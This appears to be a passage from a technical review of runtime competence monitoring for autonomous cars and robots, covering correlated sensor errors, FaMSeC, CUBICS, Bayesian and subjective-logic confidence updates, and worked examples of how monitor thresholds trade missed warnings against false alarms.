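Testing the complete car to reach the same estimate would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, while the calculation needs only 1,000.

The calculated rate is correct only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that heavy spray blinds two of them together in one encounter in 1,000. The car then misses at least one pedestrian in 1,000, about 90 times the calculated rate, yet there is a 37% chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such case. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures are rarer than one in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 encounters without one. That is more than they would need to test the car directly, which the method was meant to avoid.

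Gottschalk and colleagues measured how far neural networks depart from independence. They trained networks on standard collections of small pictures, varying the training data, the design and the starting values. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.6. For two networks that each miss a share $p$ of cases with correlation $\rho$, the chance that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

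If two networks each miss one case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both would miss the same case one time in a million. With a correlation of 0.6, both would miss it 600 times in a million. Special training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more, but their errors were still far from independent.

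These were toy problems, and a radar differs from a camera much more than one picture of a digit differs from another, so BMW's sensors may well be closer to independent than the networks in the experiment. Werling and colleagues also present independence as an assumption for a first analysis, and their full framework includes a separate study of dependent performance. The convincing evidence would come from that study, which could involve deliberately driving the car through spray, fog and low sun and recording which sensors fail together. A few thousand such encounters could reveal a shared weakness that would seldom show up in millions of ordinary miles, as long as the engineers had thought to test the right conditions.

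## Systems that estimate their own competence during use

A low crash rate over millions of miles is an average, so it doesn't show whether a car's detector works in the fog the car has just entered. Test scores and safety cases have the same limitation, because engineers complete them before anyone knows whether rain will start, a lens will get dirty or a fallen tree will block the usual route on a particular trip. If a system could estimate its competence in the present conditions, it could respond before making a mistake. A car could slow down, hand over to its driver or stop, and a delivery robot could refuse a task it would probably fail.

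### Five factors of machine self-confidence

Israelsen and colleagues compute such estimates with a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. It mainly suits software that plans with a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the chances of what happens next, and a reward for each result. "Self-confidence" here means a set of scores, each of which answers a different question about the task:

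| Factor | Question | Working implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Are the likely results good enough? | Yes |
| Solver quality | Is the planning method good enough for this task? | Yes |
| Model quality | Does the model match the real world? | No |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Did the software turn the user's wishes into the right goals? | No |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | No |

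For the expected outcome, the software simulates the task many times before starting it and compares each result with a standard that a person has set. Let $G$ be the average amount by which the runs exceed the standard, counting runs below it as zero. Let $L$ be the average shortfall, counting runs above it as zero. The score is

$$I_O=\frac{G-L}{G+L}.$$

It is 1 if every run beats the standard and −1 if every run falls short.

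In the doughnut delivery example, the truck gains 1,000 points for a delivery, loses 1,000 if the motorcycle gang catches it, and loses 100 for each time step on the road. To meet a standard of zero points, it has to deliver within ten steps. Suppose 45% of the simulated runs end in delivery with a total of 600 points, and the other 55% end in capture with a total of −1,300. Then $G$ is 270, $L$ is 715, and the score is −0.45. If the truck delivered in 80% of runs instead, the score would be 0.30.

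Israelsen and colleagues simulated one such trip 10,000 times. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its destination, so the score was negative. The truck was already following the best plan for its model, so a better planner wouldn't have helped, and the dispatcher would have done better to postpone the trip. They also ran 1,000 simulations on each of three road maps. The score was lowest on a map where the truck couldn't avoid capture and highest on one with several escape routes.

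The score can hide rare disasters. A truck that beats the standard by 10 points in 99% of runs and falls 990 points short in the rest scores zero. So does a truck with an even chance of finishing 10 points above or below the standard. Squaring the margins before averaging them, one of the variants that Israelsen and colleagues discuss, would lower the first truck's score to −0.98 and leave the second's at zero.

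The solver-quality score compares the truck's planner with a trusted planner that is better but needs too much computing power to run on the truck. The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two do equally well. On a map with 13 intersections, the trusted planner looked 9 steps ahead, and planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched it. A planner that is good enough for one map can therefore be poor on a larger one.

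Since the truck can't run the trusted planner on every new map, Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 random maps to predict how well that planner would do. This makes the score practical, but the predictor is itself learned and may be wrong about a map unlike those 341.

The missing model-quality factor is a more serious gap, because the truck's software simulates its trips with its own model of the roads and the gang. If the gang has moved to another part of town since the model was built, all 10,000 simulated trips contain the same error, and the truck may set out with a high score.

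### Reassessment after a surprise

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses a limited check on the model to decide when an outcome estimate is out of date. Before a mission, a robot simulates the task and stores the range of observations it expects at each step. During the mission, it compares its sensor readings with those predictions. If an observation is surprising enough, the robot simulates the rest of the task again from its current position and reports a new estimate.

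The surprise index is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the robot expects to see no craters with probability 0.60, one with probability 0.30, two with 0.08 and three with 0.02. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.10, the combined probability of seeing two or three. If it sees two, the index is 0.02. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so two craters would trigger a new assessment but one would not. In this example, the robot would reassess 10% of the time even if its map were perfect. Each of these false alarms uses only some computing time.

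The method was tested on a simulated robot that delivered supplies to one of three destinations on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot was given the locations of these obstacles at the start, and its sensors covered 10 squares in every direction. The obstacles stayed in place in half of the tests. In the rest, they moved after ten steps without the robot being notified.

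Each of three methods was tested in 100 attempts under each condition. One robot chose its destination at random, another chose the destination with the best estimate at the start, and the third could also reassess and change its destination along the way. When the obstacles stayed put, the two robots that used estimates made significantly more deliveries than the one that chose at random, with no difference between them. When the obstacles moved, the robot that could reassess did significantly better than the other two. In a further test with a single destination, the robot's confidence fell after obstacles appeared and rose after they disappeared.

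The comparison shows that updating an old estimate helps when the map has changed. It doesn't show that waiting for a surprise is better than reassessing every few steps, because Conlon and colleagues didn't test regular reassessment. They argue that it wastes computing power when nothing has changed. The test also favored the method because the robot's model used exactly the same rules of movement as the simulator and differed only in its map. A real robot's model will also be wrong about its wheels, the ground and its sensors, and after a surprise the robot would run its new simulations with the same faulty model.

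### A separate record for each situation

A pedestrian detector's competence in the present situation has to be estimated from its record in similar ones, because it doesn't plan anything and so has no future trips to simulate. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, at night", and keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. It expresses each count in subjective logic, which gives every estimate an uncertainty. When the car enters fog at dawn, it can look up the detector's record for foggy dawns instead of relying on the overall average.

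The car's situation may be uncertain. If the estimated chance of rain is 80%, CUBICS counts a missed pedestrian as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first checked the method on an artificial component with eight situations, each with a known failure rate. Over 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates moved towards the true rates and stayed less certain for the rare situations. They then trained a detector called YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving pictures, and tested it on the 10,000 pictures of the validation set. The baseline was a single estimate from all the results together. These are the figures for people:

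| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The single estimate doesn't show the problem in fog. With only 22 people in the foggy pictures, recall there could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%, but even 44% is far below the average. Herd and colleagues treat this as a reason either to test more in fog or to keep the car out of it. Keeping the car out until the tests are done seems right, although the evidence would be weaker if the 22 people appeared together in a few pictures.

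CUBICS can also combine the situations into an overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this gives the same 65.3% as the baseline but with 21 times the uncertainty, about as much as would remain after 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. The extra uncertainty comes from the rare situations and from doubt about how rare they are.

A few wrong weather labels can distort the estimated recall for a rare situation. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other categories to simulate a faulty weather classifier. They concluded that realistic mistakes weaken the method's benefit without changing which situations look worst. But the foggy category has so few observations that mislabeling just 1% of the clear-day results as foggy would double its estimated recall to 51%. The estimate would also look more certain, because it would be based on 64 observations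 instead of 22.

Neither experiment tested what happens when the car's estimate of the situation is uncertain, because the simulation and the picture labels specified the situation. The labels also showed which people the detector had missed. On the road, a car needs another way to identify those misses, such as a second sensor or people who check recordings afterwards. CUBICS could use data from a detector that runs in "shadow mode", where its output doesn't control the car, but somebody would still have to establish what the detector should have reported.

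Defining situations in more detail would make the record more relevant but leave less data for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, many of which would have hardly any data. Old results also keep their full weight, so a detector whose lens has gradually clouded over could keep a good record for a long time.

### Updating confidence in a safety claim

Developers normally decide before release how confident they are in the claims of a safety case, such as "the detector is accurate enough". *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes recalculating that confidence as conditions change. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving.

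They begin with the hazard and work back through a fault tree to the conditions that could contribute to it, including fog, rain, light and speed. Each condition has measurable limits. The most severe grade of fog, for example, is visibility below 60 m. They then turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. Three such networks cover the training data, the model's robustness and the tests. When the car's sensors report heavy rain, the software enters this in the networks and recalculates the probabilities that the evidence for the detector is still good enough.

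One input comes from the detector. The software runs the same picture through the neural network several times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and measures how much the answers vary. The other probabilities mostly start as experts' judgements, which operating data can later refine.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built the method as a proof of concept. Before a car used the method's output to decide whether to keep moving, someone would have to check that the detector is right about 90% of the time when the calculated confidence is 90%. The limits on safe operation also need work. An algorithm derived them from simulated drives, and two of its rules contradict each other. With the same light, fog and sun, one rule puts a car outside its permitted conditions at any speed above about 44 km/h, while the other allows 60 km/h in light rain.

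*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector's recent mistakes to update confidence in a safety claim. The detector finds traffic cones so that a car can recognise roadworks. Before use, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. While the car drives in the CARLA simulator, a monitor checks the pictures in groups of ten and records a violation for every picture in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones.

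After so many tests, new mistakes would hardly change a belief based on ordinary counting. If two pictures in a group of ten were violations, adding the ten results to the earlier 2,440 would lower belief in the claim from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add a penalty that immediately moves some belief into disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. If the penalty moved a sixth of the belief, belief would fall to about 0.80. Belief then recovers slowly over later groups without violations.

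In the simulated drives, belief fell when the detector missed cones, some of which were probably hidden behind others, and rose during a stretch without violations. After a short drive at night, some uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected little evidence. These runs show that the rule behaves as intended. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues did not compare the rule with a simpler one, such as an alarm after two violations, so it is unclear whether the extra calculation gives earlier or more reliable warnings.

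Because of the penalty, a belief of 0.80 no longer means that the detector finds 80% of cones. The number can work as an alarm, but engineers can't use it to calculate how often the car will fail. The monitor also accepts very weak evidence of success. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every picture would never cause a violation, and confidence in it would keep rising. Pictures with no cones also count as successes, so an hour on an empty road would raise confidence that the car can detect cones. These faults would be easy to correct, but it is much harder to replace the simulator, which supplied the true position of every cone.

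### Confident mistakes

A cheaper source of warnings is the detector's own score, since a low score might mean that the picture is difficult. This works for some errors, but a network can also be wrong with a very high score. A typical classifier computes an internal value for each class it knows and converts these values into shares that add up to 100%:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}.$$

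If the values for "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "bicycle" are 3, 1 and 0, the share for "vehicle" is 84%. Doubling all three values raises it to 98%. An unfamiliar object can produce large values because it has strong edges or unusual colours. Since the shares only compare the known classes with each other, the classifier then gives one class a share near 100%, even though the object belongs to none of them.

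Running the network several times with parts switched off doesn't fully solve this, because every version learned from the same pictures and may give the same wrong answer. Even the least similar networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained had strongly correlated errors. The other monitors have similar gaps. CUBICS has no record for a condition its designers didn't list, and a robot that checks for unexpected craters won't react to a broken wheel.

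A monitor may also fail for the same reason as the detector. If fog degrades the camera image so much that the weather classifier classifies it as an ordinary clear day, CUBICS will look up a recall of 65% when the right figure is closer to 25%. A separate fog sensor would be a better source of weather information than the camera the detector uses.

### Missed warnings, false alarms and the danger of stopping

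Most monitors have an adjustable threshold. Making a monitor more sensitive catches more failures but also causes more false alarms, and the best setting depends on what the car does after a warning.

In an example with invented numbers, a car drives for 100,000 minutes, and its detector is unreliable in 100 of them. Each unreliable minute has a 1% chance of causing a crash if the car carries on, so without a monitor there would be one crash on average. Any response to a correct warning is assumed to prevent that crash, but the response can itself cause a crash. Slowing down causes one crash in 100,000 responses, pulling over causes one in 10,000, and stopping in the lane causes one in 1,000.

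A tolerant monitor catches 70% of the unreliable minutes and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the good ones. A medium setting catches 90%, with false alarms in 1%, and a strict setting catches 99%, with false alarms in 5%. The last three columns give the expected number of crashes for each response:

| Monitor | Missed warnings | False alarms | Slow down | Pull over | Stop in lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
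| None | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tolerant | 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 10 | 999 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.19 |
| Strict | 1 | 4,995 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 5.10 |

When the car responds to the medium monitor's warnings by pulling over, for example, the ten missed warnings contribute 0.10 crashes. Pulling over 1,089 times, 90 of them for good reason, adds another 0.11 crashes.

The strict monitor is the best choice if the car only slows down after a warning, and the worst if it stops in its lane. If it stops, even the medium monitor causes more crashes than having no monitor. The medium monitor catches nine failures out of ten, but only 8% of its warnings are correct because good minutes are so much more common than failures.

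The example overstates the benefit of slowing down, which won't prevent every crash in reality. A better design would use several thresholds, so that slight uncertainty makes the car slow down and only high uncertainty makes it stop. It should also account for the surroundings, because stopping is much safer in a car park than on a motorway.

In accidents and tests, these responses have sometimes created danger themselves. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over, and Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction. Asking a person for help isn't always safe either. The Waymo car in Austin did so and then passed a school bus. Refusing a task before it starts avoids most of these dangers, but refusing can itself cause harm if the truck is carrying medical supplies that somebody urgently needs. An aircraft already in flight can't refuse the task or stop.

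Testers therefore need separate evidence of a monitor's catch rate. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than one unreliable minute in ten, they would need to see it catch about 30 such minutes without missing any. At the rate in the example, that would take about 500 hours of driving, with someone checking the detector's output against the truth. Testers could collect the cases faster by seeking out fog and low sun, but the resulting catch rate would apply only to those conditions.
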